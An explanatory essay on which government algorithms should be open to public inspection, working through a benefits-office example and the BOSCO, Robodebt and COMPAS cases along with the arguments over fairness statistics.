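# Which government uses of AI should be open to public inspection

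## What is there to inspect in a government AI system?

Governments use software to calculate benefits, choose which benefit claims to investigate, advise judges on sentencing and count votes. Some of these programs apply rules that officials wrote. Others apply patterns that a computer found in old records. Most people mean the second kind when they say artificial intelligence (AI), but laws and officials often use the term for both. Public inspection means that anyone may examine the system without needing permission or having to keep what they learn confidential. Controlled access means that the agency opens the system only to named people, such as auditors, researchers or defence experts, and sets conditions.

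According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 of the 36 member countries that answered its survey use AI somewhere in government, and 64% use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. (Germany and the United States did not take part.) These figures cover very different systems, and agreeing on what counts as AI is hard. In 2018 New York City convened a panel of experts to advise it on governing "automated decision systems". Levy, Chasalow and Riley recount in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (2021) that the panel spent its first months failing to agree on what such a system was. Members debated whether an Excel spreadsheet counted, and the city was reluctant to tell them which systems it used.

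### Three kinds of system

A hypothetical office that pays a housing allowance runs three programs: a calculator, a review score and a letter assistant.

The calculator works out what each household receives. Under the regulation, a household of two gets €300 if its income is no more than €1,500 a month, and 50 cents less for every euro above that. A programmer turns this rule into source code, the instructions that a program follows. A couple with €1,700 a month gets €200 whenever it applies and whichever official handles the file. Anyone who can read both the code and the regulation can compare them. BOSCO, the program that decides who qualifies for Spain's energy voucher, is a system of this kind.

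Such programs are simple, but they still go wrong. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes how programmers make mistakes when translating policy into code. Where the policy is vague, they also settle its meaning themselves, which amounts to making policy without the authority to do so. Officials can also blame the software for their own decisions. When Stanford's medical centre put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff for Covid-19 vaccines, its personnel blamed a "very complex algorithm". Levy and colleagues point out that the algorithm had applied the rules that the decision makers gave it.

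The review score picks claims for checking. It is a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the estimated chance of some outcome, here an incorrect claim. Nobody writes the rule. A statistician feeds past claims and their outcomes into a training program, which finds the model weights, the numbers that best link the facts of a claim to its outcome. In a simple statistical model these weights are called coefficients, and the whole model might read:

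z = −4 + 1.2 × (changes of income in the past year) + 0.8 (if the claimant lives alone)

estimated chance of an incorrect claim = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a claimant who lives alone and whose income changed twice, z is −0.8 and the estimated chance is 31%. For someone with a partner and a steady income, z is −4 and the chance is under 2%. The office checks everyone above 25%. The weight of 0.8 for living alone came from the records, and no official decided that living alone should count against a claimant. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used in sentencing, also estimates a chance from facts about a person.

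The letter assistant summarises claimants' letters and drafts replies. It runs on a language model, which is a large neural network trained on text. A neural network does sums much like the one above, but in many layers, each layer taking the results of the one before as its input, and a large language model has billions of weights. There is no single weight in it for "lives alone". The office did not train this model either. It rents the model from a company and steers it with written instructions: summarise the letter, list any change of income, give no legal advice. (Neural networks can also produce risk scores or match faces, so the boundary with statistical models follows the method and its complexity, whatever the purpose.)

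These systems also enter an office by different routes. The OECD observes that agencies usually acquire risk-scoring tools through formal procedures and have them built for one task, whereas civil servants can use a general-purpose language model through a chat window, sometimes on a personal account and without approval. When that happens, the office may have no contract, instructions or log to disclose. Most governments limit generative AI to lower-risk work such as drafting and search, but 15 of the 36 countries use it for reports or summaries that inform decisions. A summary that omits a claimant's illness can lead to a refusal, just as a bad score can.

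### What the office could disclose

| Item | What it is at the benefits office | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The calculator; the few lines that run the review score | What rule does the software apply? |
| Model weights | −4, 1.2 and 0.8 for the review score; billions of numbers for the assistant | What did the model learn? |
| Training data | Past claims, with the outcomes that investigators recorded | From whose cases did it learn, and to predict what? |
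| Evaluations | Error rates of the score by group; checks of summaries against the original letters | How often is it wrong, and for whom? |
| Instructions to the language model | The text that tells the assistant how to treat a letter | What task did the office set? |
| Logs | Each score, what the official then did, and any appeal | What happened to people? |

The source code contains nearly everything there is to inspect in the calculator but almost nothing in the review score, because the score's program only multiplies and adds, and would run just as well with different weights. If an agency publishes this code but withholds the weights, the public can't see how much each factor counts toward the score.

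A reader who finds the 0.8 coefficient learns that the office treats living alone as a warning sign, but can't tell whether it is one. Perhaps investigators used to check single people more often and therefore found more errors among them. Only the training data, the records from which the model learned, can settle that. The data also show what the model predicts, which may differ from what the agency says it is for. Levy and colleagues describe a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that ranks homeless people for permanent housing by predicting who will cost public services the most in the coming year. People who cost more may also need more help, but young people can cost little now and suffer more over the long term, so the tool could rank them too low. Choosing cost as the target was a policy decision, but the code doesn't identify it as one.

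An evaluation is a test of how a system performs. Suppose the office runs its scoring model on old claims it knows to be correct, and the model flags 150 of 1,000 people living alone and 30 of 1,000 people in couples. The false positive rate, the share of people with correct claims who are flagged, is then 15% for people living alone and 3% for people in couples. Someone has to run the model on real cases with known outcomes to find these rates, because the code and the weights do not show them.

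Logs can reveal mistakes that every other item misses. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* recounts the case of a state program that used software to decide who should get a caregiver. The form had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" because the person was an amputee. The software may have run exactly as designed, so finding the mistake requires comparing the case record with the person's actual condition.

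Auditors' terms for access to these items vary in meaning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which only lets the auditor enter inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, which adds the weights and internal workings. It puts source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own evaluations in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Under these definitions, an auditor with full access to the weights can study how the model works and retrain it, but can't examine the data it was trained on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) instead includes the source code and training procedure in white-box access, though typically not the training data. Because two auditors may both report white-box access after seeing different things, it is clearer to name the items.

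Black-box access is still useful. An inspector could enter the same invented household twice, once with a partner and once without, and compare the scores. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should get at least this much access, because it yields evidence about the system in use and because anyone can query a program repeatedly, which nobody can do with a human personnel department. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but show how they mislead. The results depend on which cases the auditor thinks to try, and a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the outputs for those cases without fixing the flaw. An auditor can use queries to establish that a difference exists, but generally needs the code, the weights or the data to find its cause or where else it occurs.

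### Five levels of disclosure

An agency can open a system to five different degrees.

1. A register entry. The agency lists the system in an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms or AI systems that government bodies use, with its purpose and a contact. Only six of the 36 countries in the OECD survey had an open register.
2. Published evaluations. Anyone can read how the system performed in tests, including its error rates for different groups.
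3. Controlled access. Named people may examine some or all of the items in the table, for instance in a secure room or through a connection that lets them run tests without copying the weights.
4. Published code. Anyone can read the source code and, where the agency uses a language model, the instructions it gives to that model, since these do the work that rules do elsewhere.
5. Published weights. Anyone can obtain the numbers that the model learned and run it.

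The order is only a rough guide. A court's expert under controlled access may see training data that no agency could responsibly publish, because it consists of people's files. Published code is open to everyone but may contain very little. How much a level reveals depends on the kind of system. Published code reveals nearly everything about the calculator, but understanding the review score also requires its three coefficients. The letter assistant's weights may be public before the office discloses anything, because some governments use models with open weights, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone may download and run. A claimant could then run the same model at home and still not know what the office had instructed it to do with the letter.

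An agency can disclose only what it holds. The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay on US public records law, cites a study that found nearly half of 157 AI uses in federal agencies came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers only records an agency controls, and the code of a licensed product often stays with the vendor.

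### Inspection, explanation and licensing

An explanation covers one decision about one person. If an office stops a claimant's allowance, it might say, "We reviewed your claim because you live alone and your income changed twice." The claimant could then object that their income never changed, but couldn't learn from the explanation that the score wrongly flags people living alone five times as often as couples. Inspection could reveal that, but the published model wouldn't show which facts the office had entered about this claimant.

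Explanation and public disclosure also serve different interests. A right to an explanation can, in theory, leave a vendor's secrets untouched, and the Knight Institute essay observes that technology companies have taken up the debate about explainable AI while resisting public disclosure. The essay also objects to scholars who think it enough for an agency to justify its rules and show that it followed them. On that view, much of the system could stay secret, and the public would have no part in judging whether the rules were good or whether the agency should use such a system at all. The essay adds that people subject to police algorithms usually want to prevent the decision rather than have it explained to them.

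Disclosure works through journalists, researchers and advocacy groups who read on behalf of others, so some of them need the skill and funding to do it. *Open Algorithms*, an Open Government Partnership report on a meeting of French, Dutch and New Zealand officials, concedes that the average person is unlikely to have the time or technical knowledge to look into source code. This is a weaker objection to public inspection than it seems, since few people read court judgments or audit reports either. But published code is no substitute for telling claimants in ordinary words what happened to them. France treats these as separate duties, with one official guide on opening source code and another on accountability for public algorithms.

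Inspection requires only that people may read and test the code. An open-source licence also permits them to reuse, change and pass it on, so that a neighbouring town could adopt the calculator for its own allowance. An agency could publish its code for inspection and reserve every other right. The case for reuse rests partly on money, because the American federal source code policy tells agencies to look for an existing solution before they pay for custom code. Someone who thinks a town should not give away software it paid for may still think its residents should be able to read it.

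### Why expect more of the state than of a company?

High-stakes decisions seldom rest on one person's judgment, so *When is automated decision making legitimate?* rejects the comparison between inspecting a program and inspecting an official's mind. Bureaucracies make these decisions, and they have written rules, reasons and appeals because individual officials are inconsistent and hard to read. An office that replaces its manual with a model removes something people could consult and dispute, and it owes them an equivalent.

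Companies have bureaucracies too, but United States law often requires government decisions to have a rational basis and mostly leaves private firms free to decide badly. The textbook chapter attributes this difference to monopoly. Someone turned down by one lender can try another, but only the government makes certain decisions. Still, few people would accept a bank that decided on mortgages by tossing a coin, and where a whole industry buys the same screening software, a rejected applicant may have no alternative there either.

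The state can also compel people. Michigan had outside firms automate its unemployment benefit applications in 2013. The system malfunctioned, and the state wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Many of them lost part of their wages or had to pay penalties. Levy and colleagues note that the people who depend most on public services encounter such systems most often, frequently without notice or any way to opt out. Indiana privatised and automated its welfare applications in 2007, and more than a million denials followed, many of them mistaken. Poor families in Indiana could not take their applications elsewhere, as customers treated this way by a bank can.

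## When software applies a legal rule, is its code part of the law?

The calculator in the housing office turns a regulation into instructions for a computer. Some campaigners think the public has the same claim to read those instructions as to read the regulation. One of them is Javier de la Cueva, lawyer for Civio, a Spanish non-profit that monitors public institutions. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) takes its title from a lawsuit he brought against the Spanish state. The argument runs as follows:

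1. Law must be public, because people cannot follow or rely on rules that they cannot read.
2. A program that decides who is entitled to something fixes what the law means in practice.
3. Therefore the program's code must be public.

Few people would dispute the first premise for benefits. Governments do keep some rules secret, such as the sums at which a tax office opens an audit, but those rules determine whom officials check, not who is entitled to a benefit. A claimant who learns the income limit for a benefit and truthfully reports an income below it has done nothing wrong. The second premise is harder to defend, as is the step from there to the conclusion, and Spanish courts spent years on both.

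### How BOSCO turned down eligible people

Spain has subsidised the electricity bills of poor households since 2009. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, the government tightened the rules after a court ruling in 2016, and everyone had to register again by the end of 2018. By then about 1.5 million beneficiaries had approval, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. Many people never applied, but more than half a million did so unsuccessfully. Someone earning less than €470 a month stood to lose €137 a year.

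People apply through their electricity company, which enters their details into BOSCO, a program belonging to the ministry responsible for energy. BOSCO compares the details with government records and returns a green or red flag without giving reasons. The company passes the result on and cannot change it. An applicant who disagrees has to complain to a consumer office.

In 2018 Civio and Spain's competition regulator built a website where people could check whether they qualified. Dozens of people then called Civio to say they had met the conditions but been refused. On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and anything else that would explain how it worked. The ministry did not answer, so Civio complained to the Council of Transparency and Good Governance, which handles freedom of information requests. In February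 2019 the council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code.

The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases, which lists the situations an applicant might be in and the program's response to each. Civio used these documents and the callers' accounts to identify two errors.

The first error affected widowed pensioners. Under the regulation, an applicant can qualify for the discount in any of several ways, among them a low income, a large family, and a minimum pension with little other income. According to AlgorithmWatch, BOSCO refused a widowed pensioner who applied on grounds of income and earned too much, even if she qualified as a pensioner. The program stopped at the first condition, although the regulation joined its conditions with "or". The second error affected large families, from whom the program demanded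 a form of consent that the rules did not require. Civio reported both errors to the ministry and kept asking for the code so that it could look for others.

### Is the rule in the regulation or in the program?

In December 2021, the court that first heard the case rejected the second premise. It held that an administrative body makes the decision and that BOSCO is a tool for one step of the procedure. The court also held that the regulation makes a decision lawful, and that an applicant who disagrees can challenge the decision. The National Court upheld the ruling in April 2024.

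This reply has considerable merit. If BOSCO were the law, the widowed pensioner would have no complaint, because the program would by definition have applied the law correctly. The decision to refuse her counts as an error only because the regulation ranks above the program. Taken literally, then, the claim that code is law would harm the people it is meant to protect.

Even if the code is not part of the law, it can determine what people receive. Until somebody corrects an error in the program, every pensioner it affects gets the program's answer instead of the one the regulation requires. An official who misreads a rule gets only their own cases wrong, but a program repeats the mistake in every case where it applies the rule. Civio reports that the Supreme Court later called this a "multiplier effect".

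The right to appeal does not solve the problem, because an applicant must first suspect that something went wrong. The widowed pensioner received a refusal from her electricity company with no explanation, and could reasonably have concluded that she earned too much. *El impacto del Caso Bosco* (Wisner Glusko, 2025) describes how Spain's data protection agency found three infringements in the way the ministry ran the system. The ministry had not arranged for a person to reconsider BOSCO's decisions on request, had not assessed the risks to applicants, and had not told them that a program was making the decisions. Even when an appeal succeeds, it corrects only that applicant's case unless someone also reports the error to the programmers.

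The conclusion may not follow from the second premise. If people are entitled to know the rule as the office applies it, a clear description might be enough, and most of them would understand it better than code. The first court thought the functional analysis and the test cases already showed how BOSCO worked.

Design documents can reveal that officials misread the law, as the BOSCO documents did, but they cannot show that the programmers followed the design. Suppose the regulation grants the discount to anyone whose income is equal to or below the limit, and the functional analysis repeats this correctly, but a programmer types "<" where the rule needs "≤". Everyone whose income is exactly at the limit now gets a red flag, yet the program passes every test that uses incomes well above or well below the limit. To find the mistake, someone has to read that line of code or test that exact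 income.

### What the Supreme Court ordered

On 11 September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio, though it did not accept that code is law. Civio had argued that BOSCO had no copyright protection, because Spanish copyright law excludes regulations, official acts and official translations of them, and BOSCO translated a regulation into computer language. In the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the judges held that BOSCO is a computer program covered by copyright, and neither a regulation nor an administrative act.

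Civio won on freedom of information grounds instead. Under Spain's 2013 transparency law, software held by a public body is public information, so anyone may ask for it, and the government may refuse only if one of the law's exceptions applies. Even then, the government must show that refusal is justified and proportionate, and the court weighs the interest the exception protects against the interest in access.

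In Civio's favor, the court considered that BOSCO automatically determines a social right for people who badly need it and gives no reasons. Any reasons are in the parameters written into the code, so a reader can use the code to check the program against the regulation. The court added that Spain had no independent authority supervising such programs.

The government relied mainly on two exceptions.

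**Intellectual property.** The court agreed that the state owned the copyright in BOSCO but held that a mere risk of unauthorised use could not defeat the request. Copyright exists to reward creators and let them recover their investment. The state had written BOSCO to carry out a public duty and was not competing in a market, so these purposes carried little weight. (A private supplier that sells its software could make a stronger claim.)

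A senior IT official had warned that attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws, then use them to reach databases holding people's tax records, disabilities or status as victims of gender violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* notes that he also warned of outsiders mining cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government security body, had advised that disclosing any application's source code makes its vulnerabilities more severe.

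The Tribunal Supremo let these findings of fact stand but reasoned that a risk common to any software was not enough to justify withholding the code. Otherwise, nobody could ever obtain the code of a government program, and an exception that the law requires courts to weigh would become absolute. The code contained no applicants' data. Designers can usually foresee such risks and strengthen a system against them, and independent readers may find flaws that its owners missed. The judges also pointed out that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app.

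This reasoning rules out a blanket refusal, but a ministry that could point to a specific weakness in a program would still have a case for withholding code. Even then, it might have to release part of it. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) argued that the government had never explained why it could not release part of the code, and at the hearing Civio offered to accept only the lines that produce the decision. An attacker would probably learn less from those lines than from the ones that connect BOSCO to the tax and social security databases.

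The court overturned the earlier rulings and recognised Civio's right to BOSCO's source code, which is narrower than an order to publish it. The judges observed that the ministry could reduce the risk of copying by attaching conditions, such as a ban on passing the code on or a duty of confidentiality. They offered the ban as an example of a possible safeguard, although Wisner Glusko treats it as part of the ruling. If the ministry imposed such conditions, Civio could read the code but the public still could not.

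German authorities have released code in this way. One person obtained the code of the Wahl-O-Mat, a website that helps voters compare parties, but nobody else did, for copyright reasons. AlgorithmWatch also mentions a requester who had to visit a ministry to read the code of an auditing tool on a screen.

### Did Civio need the code?

Spanish legal scholars disagree about the judgment. Wisner Glusko cites Ponce Solé, who calls it a landmark, and Huergo Lora, who calls it "más ruido que nueces" (more noise than substance). Tahirí Moreno (2025) makes the most specific criticism in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*. He welcomes the outcome but thinks the court got a basic fact wrong when it accepted Civio's claim that nobody could check BOSCO properly without its code.

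He points out that the conditions for the discount are fixed and leave officials no discretion. Anyone can therefore tell whether the flag is wrong by comparing an applicant's papers with the regulation, without seeing the code or the technical specification. Code would matter more for a system based on machine learning, where no regulation states the rule. In his view, the real fault was that the ministry let a program issue refusals without reasons, which the right to read public documents cannot make up for, and had no official check them. An official who did would soon have noticed the error.

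He is right about individual cases, and BOSCO supports his view, since Civio found both known errors without the code. But his method requires the applicant's file. Civio had only the files of people who called, and could not use them to find errors that nobody had noticed.

The ministry could also have let people search for mistakes through a public web page that ran invented households through BOSCO's rules, with no connection to real records. If there are three routes to the discount, each of which a household either meets or does not, and the household may apply under any of them, there are 24 combinations to test. Trying them could have exposed the widowed pensioner's problem in an afternoon. The page would be less reliable for finding mistakes at an exact income limit or in unusual families, because someone has to think of the case first. Reading the code avoids that difficulty, so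 it was a useful check, though not the only one. Tahirí Moreno's point also weakens the case for secrecy, because the rules in the code can hardly be confidential if it only repeats a public regulation.

It is not clear whether the ministry has handed over the code. Civio's page on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, offers the functional analysis and the test cases but not the code, and reports no errors found in the code. In August 2026, eleven months after the judgment, Vink (2026) wrote in *Hidden automated decisions for social services* that Civio was preparing new requests to other agencies and recording which of them failed to follow the ruling. Knowledge of BOSCO's errors therefore still comes from the design documents and the people who called.

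The ruling's reach is also uncertain. Civio says it applies to every public algorithm that affects citizens. Tahirí Moreno replies that its direct effect is limited to BOSCO, although he expects other courts to follow the reasoning. The Supreme Court may soon give them more guidance. The day before the judgment, it agreed to hear a dispute over the program that the Madrid region uses to draw lots for its civil service examination boards.

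### France treats code as a document

People requesting government source code in France do not have to show that it resembles law. In 2015 the country's freedom of information authority decided that source code written by the administration was a document like any other. The Digital Republic Law of 2016 put this into statute, as explained in *The social value of the freedom to study source code* from the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for software that anyone may study and reuse. This basis for access is simpler than the one in premise 2. It is also broader, because it covers programs that make no decisions about people. The French rule later helped campaigners obtain old versions of the family benefits agency's risk score.

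The right has limits. In June 2019 the highest administrative court ruled against publishing an algorithm that a university used to select students. An agency can also comply without being of much help. In 2016 the French government released the code of APB, the national system that allocated university places to school-leavers, as scanned pages. *Open Algorithms: Lessons Learned from the Open Data Movement*, by Domagala, Pénicaud and Chignard, who worked on transparency policy for the British and French governments, describes the release and notes that developers had to retype the code before they could analyse it. People could read the scanned pages but could not search them or run the program on invented applicants to see who got a place. Retyping also introduces errors, so a reader who finds a mistake must first check that it was in the original. A useful disclosure order would therefore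 require a working file of the version the agency uses.

The same paper reports that few people in France request information about algorithms or appeal against their results, and that agencies hardly ever have to answer for faulty algorithms. A right to see the code is worth little if nobody can make an agency act on what readers find, and Australia is the clearest example of this.

### Would published code have stopped Robodebt?

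Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients under a scheme later known as Robodebt. The benefits agency compared the income people had reported to it with their annual income in tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period. Where people did not supply payslips, the agency spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

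Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Mia works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earning $2,000 in each, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. She receives $500 for each of those, or $6,500 in all, which is the correct amount, so she owes the government nothing.

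The program has only her annual income of $26,000:

assumed income per fortnight = 26,000 / 26 = $1,000

assumed benefit per fortnight = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $75

assumed debt = 13 × (500 − 75) = $5,525

Mia gets a demand for $5,525 because the program has moved half of her wages into months when she had none. To clear herself, she must find payslips that may be several years old.

Few cases would support publishing code as strongly as this one. The law required income to be assessed by the fortnight, but the program divided an annual figure by 26. A welfare lawyer who read the code in 2015 would have seen the problem at once and might have brought a challenge before most of the letters went out.

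The royal commission that investigated the scheme, and reported in July 2023, found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in late 2014 that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to ministers in 2015 left out this advice. By early 2017 journalists and welfare groups had publicly explained the averaging method. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions, ruled several times that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, which would have brought the question before a higher court, and it did not change its practice. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not cite them. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

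So the method was public for nearly three years while the scheme went on. The public did not have the 2014 legal advice or the tribunal's decisions, either of which would have helped Mia more than the code. In Spain, Civio could report BOSCO's errors to a ministry that had not meant to refuse widowed pensioners. But Robodebt's program did what officials wanted, and they stopped only after a lawsuit.

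## What did secrecy hide in sentencing scores such as COMPAS?

Civio could compare BOSCO with a regulation, and a lawyer could have compared Robodebt's program with a statute. A defendant cannot check a high risk score this way, because no law fixes how many points someone should get for being 19 or out of work. The best-known such score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Its owner has never published the weights, but journalists and statisticians have studied it from the outside for a decade, so it is a good test of how much people can learn about a closed model.

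### What goes into COMPAS and what comes out

Northpointe, a company now called equivant, supplies COMPAS to courts, jails and corrections departments. Staff complete a questionnaire of 137 items from a person's criminal file and an interview. Some items count arrests. Others ask, for example, how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Most items serve to identify needs such as housing or drug treatment, and the rest feed the risk scores. The company's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the risk of violent reoffending, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) reproduce in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*:

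raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × problems with education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The guide leaves out the weights and does not explain how the answers add up to a measure such as "history of violence". The software converts the raw score to a number from 1 to 10 by ranking it against the scores of a comparison group. Scores up to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The same answers could therefore produce a 6 in one place and an 8 in another, if fewer people in the second comparison group had long records.

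### The defendant who could check the answers but not the sum

In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge received a background report with a COMPAS bar chart that showed high risk on all three bars. The report cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence was, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision, ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history under supervision and the risk assessment.

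Loomis appealed on due process grounds, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He argued that he had a right to accurate information at sentencing and could not check a secret formula, that using the score meant judging him by the behaviour of a group, and that the score took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). On accuracy, it reasoned that Loomis had the same report as the sentencing judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, so he could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score misleading. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

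Under this reasoning, a judge can treat the score as a second opinion and weigh it against the rest of the file. But COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, as the court noted, and the sentencing judge had already counted Loomis's history against him. Without knowing how COMPAS weighted its inputs, nobody in the courtroom could tell how much the score added beyond that history.

Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used a defendant's sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor. The state thought the software asked men and women the same questions and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. The court did not need to know which was right, because it held that either use made the scores more accurate.

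It did restrict what judges may do with them. They may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. A report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- the company treats the weights and the calculation as proprietary and has not disclosed them;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
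- some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings has reason to trust the score less, but still doesn't know whether it is too high or too low for this defendant. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a Harvard Law Review note, points out that neither Loomis nor the court knew the method. Later evidence on how judges use the score is limited. Loudermilk Bhatia (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism*, a University of Chicago thesis, found that risk levels in Wisconsin did not always correspond to sentence length. This is what one would expect if judges followed the court's limits.

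### What ProPublica measured in Florida

The warning about minority offenders drew partly on work that the news organisation ProPublica had published two months before the ruling. Its reporters used Florida's strong open-records laws to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and some other minor matters. They had two years of records for 7,214 people. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

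| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have had a medium or high COMPAS score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have had a low score.

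Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, argued in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters had used the wrong statistics and that the scores were equally accurate for black and white defendants. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and that likelihood was similar for both groups. Among defendants scored as higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, 2016) also concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

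### How both sides could be right

Suppose a score rates people in two groups of 1,000 as high or low risk. In group A, 500 people reoffend, and in group B, 200 do. In each group, the score rates 60% of the reoffenders as high risk, and 60% of the people it rates as high risk go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high, reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Rated high, do not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
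| All who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

People with a high rating are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, yet people who don't reoffend are four times as likely to get a high rating if they are in group A. Group A has more reoffenders, so the score flags more people there, and the mistaken flags fall on a smaller number of non-reoffenders.

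The same relation holds for any score. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. Among N people, the score correctly flags N × p × (1 − false negative rate). For each correct flag it makes (1 − precision) / precision mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken flags by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

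In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and the formula returns the 45% and 23% in the table. When base rates differ, a score that still makes mistakes cannot have equal precision, equal false negative rates and equal false positive rates. Whoever sets it has to give something up. To cut group A's false positive rate to 10% at the same precision, the score could flag only 125 people there, and it would miss 425 of the 500 reoffenders. Humerick (2020), in *Reprogramming Fairness*, accordingly finds that both sides' claims about COMPAS were true. (Amsterdam faced a choice between such measures when it tested a welfare fraud model.)

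This dispute was about which mistakes matter most, and partly about the data, so publishing the weights would not have ended it. The base rates count arrests, not crimes, and ProPublica quotes researchers on a rival tool who suspected that bias in the justice system distorts measured reoffending. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the 63% overstates how many of the flagged black defendants offended again, which weakens the company's claim of equal precision.

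ProPublica also made a mistake, which others found because it had published its data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the two-year dataset contained too many reoffenders because it lacked a proper assessment-date cut-off. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the precision figures, but has little effect on the widely reported false positive and false negative rates.

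### What nobody outside could establish

ProPublica worked out whom the errors affected using only scores and outcomes, without seeing COMPAS's code. In the same records, 61.2% of men with a high score reoffended, compared with 47.5% of women, so officials who interpreted the score the same way for both sexes would overestimate women's risk of reoffending. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

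The reporters could not tell from the records what caused the differences. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe gave them the basics of its formula shortly before publication, including its use of education and employment, but did not disclose the calculations. The reporters tried to isolate the effect of race by adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and later offending, and estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score.

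Rudin and her colleagues, statisticians and computer scientists at Duke University, thought this estimate was unsound and tried to reconstruct the formula. They started with people who had no earlier arrests and no known record, who should have the lowest scores possible for their age. If the guide's formula were right, those scores would lie on a straight line when plotted against age, but they followed a curve. The researchers estimated that an extra year of age lowers the violence score about eight times as much at 20 as at 50.

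The curved effect of age matters for the argument about race because black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger. Rudin and colleagues criticise ProPublica for treating the effect of age as a straight line. ProPublica's published model used three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45), but these have a similar weakness, since treating everyone under 25 alike may make an effect of being 18 look like an effect of race. After removing their own estimate of the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues could predict the rest of the score almost as well without race as with it. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends on race weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

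No one could reach more than a probable conclusion, because the researchers had none of the answers about education, work or drug use. They first found that criminal history barely affected the score, but the company replied that they had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, a clearer pattern began to appear, as they report in Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. The company also said the formula in its guide was an "informal" description that left out transformations of the variables. The researchers answered, "It is an equation!" By then, researchers had spent almost four years arguing over a calculation that the company could have printed on one page.

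The company also made a stronger point, that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables and the scoring. If so, the state could check its own tool despite the secrecy. But as Rudin and colleagues observe, the people being scored do not have that access.

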